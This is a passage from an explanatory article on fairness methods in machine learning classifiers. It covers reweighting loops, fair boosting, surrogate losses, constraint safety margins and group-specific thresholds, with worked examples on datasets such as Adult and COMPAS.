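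These tests cannot show whether the method recovers true labels, since nobody knows them. To test that, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the MNIST training images to 2, then required the network to predict 2 for 10% of images, the digit's true frequency. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with the loop, and 97.9% for a network trained on the true labels. The loop recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had to supply the true frequency. A lender usually has no equivalent figure for how many people in each group would repay.

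### Error-driven weights in boosting and near the boundary

Boosting retrains in every round, so it can adjust the weights for fairness without a separate loop. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) multiplies the weight of some misclassified examples by an extra factor of 1 + u. For positives, u is the current gap in false negative rates between groups, and only the group with the higher rate gets the extra weight. A similar rule for negatives uses false positive rates.

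AdaFair measures these rates on all the stumps combined so far. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi measured them on the newest stump alone, the sum of the two gaps on Adult was 52 percentage points higher. A single stump's errors can differ greatly from the full classifier's, so weights that correct the stump may not correct the classifier.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, also change how the weight is divided within a cell. After each round, they multiply the total weight of a group's positives by approximately

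(overall true positive rate) / (the group's true positive rate)

In the second population, the first update would be 1.025 for group 1 and 0.932 for group 0. The method then distributes the cell's weight in proportion to exp(−κφ), where φ is the distance of a person's score from the decision boundary and κ is a setting. This gives more weight to people near the boundary, whose predictions are most likely to flip on slightly different data. On Adult, the method reduced the test gap from 9.13 percentage points to 0.08, and accuracy fell only from 84.50% to 84.34%.

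That gap is suspiciously small. With a typical Adult test set, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so even a classifier with no true gap would usually show one of a point or more. Hu and colleagues report similar gaps on COMPAS (0.06 points) and a synthetic dataset (0.02 points), and all three would very rarely occur by chance. The test data may have influenced the choice of settings. Hu and colleagues say they chose the settings by cross-validation on the training data, but they also chart test results for many combinations.

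### Satisfying a stand-in for the gap

The loops described so far measure the gap by counting actual decisions. Many other methods put the gap directly into the training loss, where counting doesn't work. A decision jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so gradient descent gets no information about which way to move. These methods replace the decision with a smooth function of the score.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the two versions the surrogate-fairness gap. They mainly analyze demographic parity, but true positive rates have the same problem. Suppose a classifier accepts people with scores above zero, and a linear stand-in compares average scores. In group 1, all ten positives score 1. In group 0, nine positives score −1 and one scores 19. Both averages are 1, so the stand-in is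 perfectly satisfied, but the true positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0.

Scores far from the boundary cause this problem, and they occur in real data. With a linear stand-in, Yao and colleagues classified 7.6% of the points in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS as outliers of this kind. They recommend a steep sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, so that one extreme score counts for no more than one decision. If the sigmoid is within γ of the true decision for everyone and the stand-in gap is at most ε, the true gap is at most ε + 2γ. The paper states a bound half this size, which cannot be right because the two gaps coincide as γ approaches zero. A steeper sigmoid makes γ smaller but flattens the gradient for most people, which makes training harder.

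Yao and colleagues found that balancing the group sizes before training with a constraint on predictions made the predictions fairer, but sometimes less accurate. Balanced data may therefore be more useful alongside such a constraint than as a replacement for it.

### Gaps that reopen on new data

Closing the true gap on the training data does not guarantee a small gap among new people. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that if a constraint limits what the classifier can do, a classifier that just meets it on a large training sample violates it in the population about half the time. Training pushes the gap up to the limit because a larger gap allows better accuracy. Because of sampling error, the population gap is then about equally likely to fall above or below that limit. If several constraints apply, the chance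 of meeting them all is lower still.

The remedy is a safety margin. Xue and colleagues require the classifier to meet the constraint on every distribution close enough to the training data, which works out to roughly

(measured value) + z × (standard error) ≤ (limit)

where z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of compliance. On Adult, over 100 repetitions with a demographic parity constraint, ordinary training complied about half the time, and the adjusted version complied about as often as intended. Aiming for 95% raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

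When groups are small, the measured gap in true positive rates must be well below the allowed gap. In the 1,000-person example, with 240 and 80 positives and true positive rates near 0.75, the standard error of the gap is 0.056. To be 95% confident that group 1's rate exceeds group 0's by no more than 0.10, the developer would have to bring the measured gap down to 0.008.

Large neural networks pose a more basic problem because they can fit their training data perfectly. A network that does so has no error gap on that data, so an error-driven loop doesn't change the training weights, even if the gap is large among new people. The developer has to measure the gap on separate validation data instead, which Jiang and Nachum mention as an option. Even then, changing the weights may have little effect if training continues for long enough.

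### Setting thresholds after training

For the ideal group-aware classifier, changing the weights only moves each group's threshold, so the developer could move the thresholds directly instead. This requires no retraining, and it works even if the weights hardly affect what the learner produces.

It also allows a guarantee for small samples. Suppose the developer holds out some data and sets a group's threshold just above the score of its k-th lowest-scoring positive, out of m. If there are no ties, the group's true false negative rate then follows a Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution. This depends only on k and m, so it holds for any classifier, however inaccurate. FaiREE, a 2022 method by Li, Zou and Zhang, uses this kind of argument to find accurate thresholds that keep the gap within a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

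If the two groups have 240 and 80 held-out positives, thresholds that reject the lowest quarter of each group's positives keep the true gap below about 0.11 with 95% probability. Ten times as many positives would reduce this bound to about 0.035. The guarantee holds if future applicants come from the same population and the labels are correct.

A developer can also change the trade-off between fairness and accuracy later by adjusting the thresholds. In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi built on an approach in which a model for each group estimates the log-odds, and a quick search then finds the thresholds for any permitted gap. Applying thresholds to an ordinary model can reduce accuracy more than training a model for fairness from the start. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the features so that scores near the boundary move closer to the thresholds of the fairest classifier, which increases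 the accuracy gained when the developer permits a larger gap.

They tested this with demographic parity on Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets. Their method offered a better range of trade-offs, measured by hypervolume, than ordinary thresholds on all four, although the difference on Adult was small (0.801 compared with 0.785). On two of the four, it also beat a method that needs a separate training run for each trade-off. Their method does not yet cover equalized odds.

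All these thresholds require decisions to use group membership. Where that is not possible, the developer can still deploy a group-blind classifier trained with error-driven weights or the reductions approach, but this can reduce accuracy. On COMPAS, Jiang and Nachum's loop reduced the demographic parity violation to 0.016 with an error rate of 35.4% when the classifier had group membership as an input. Without that input, the violation was 0.026 and the error rate was 42.6%.
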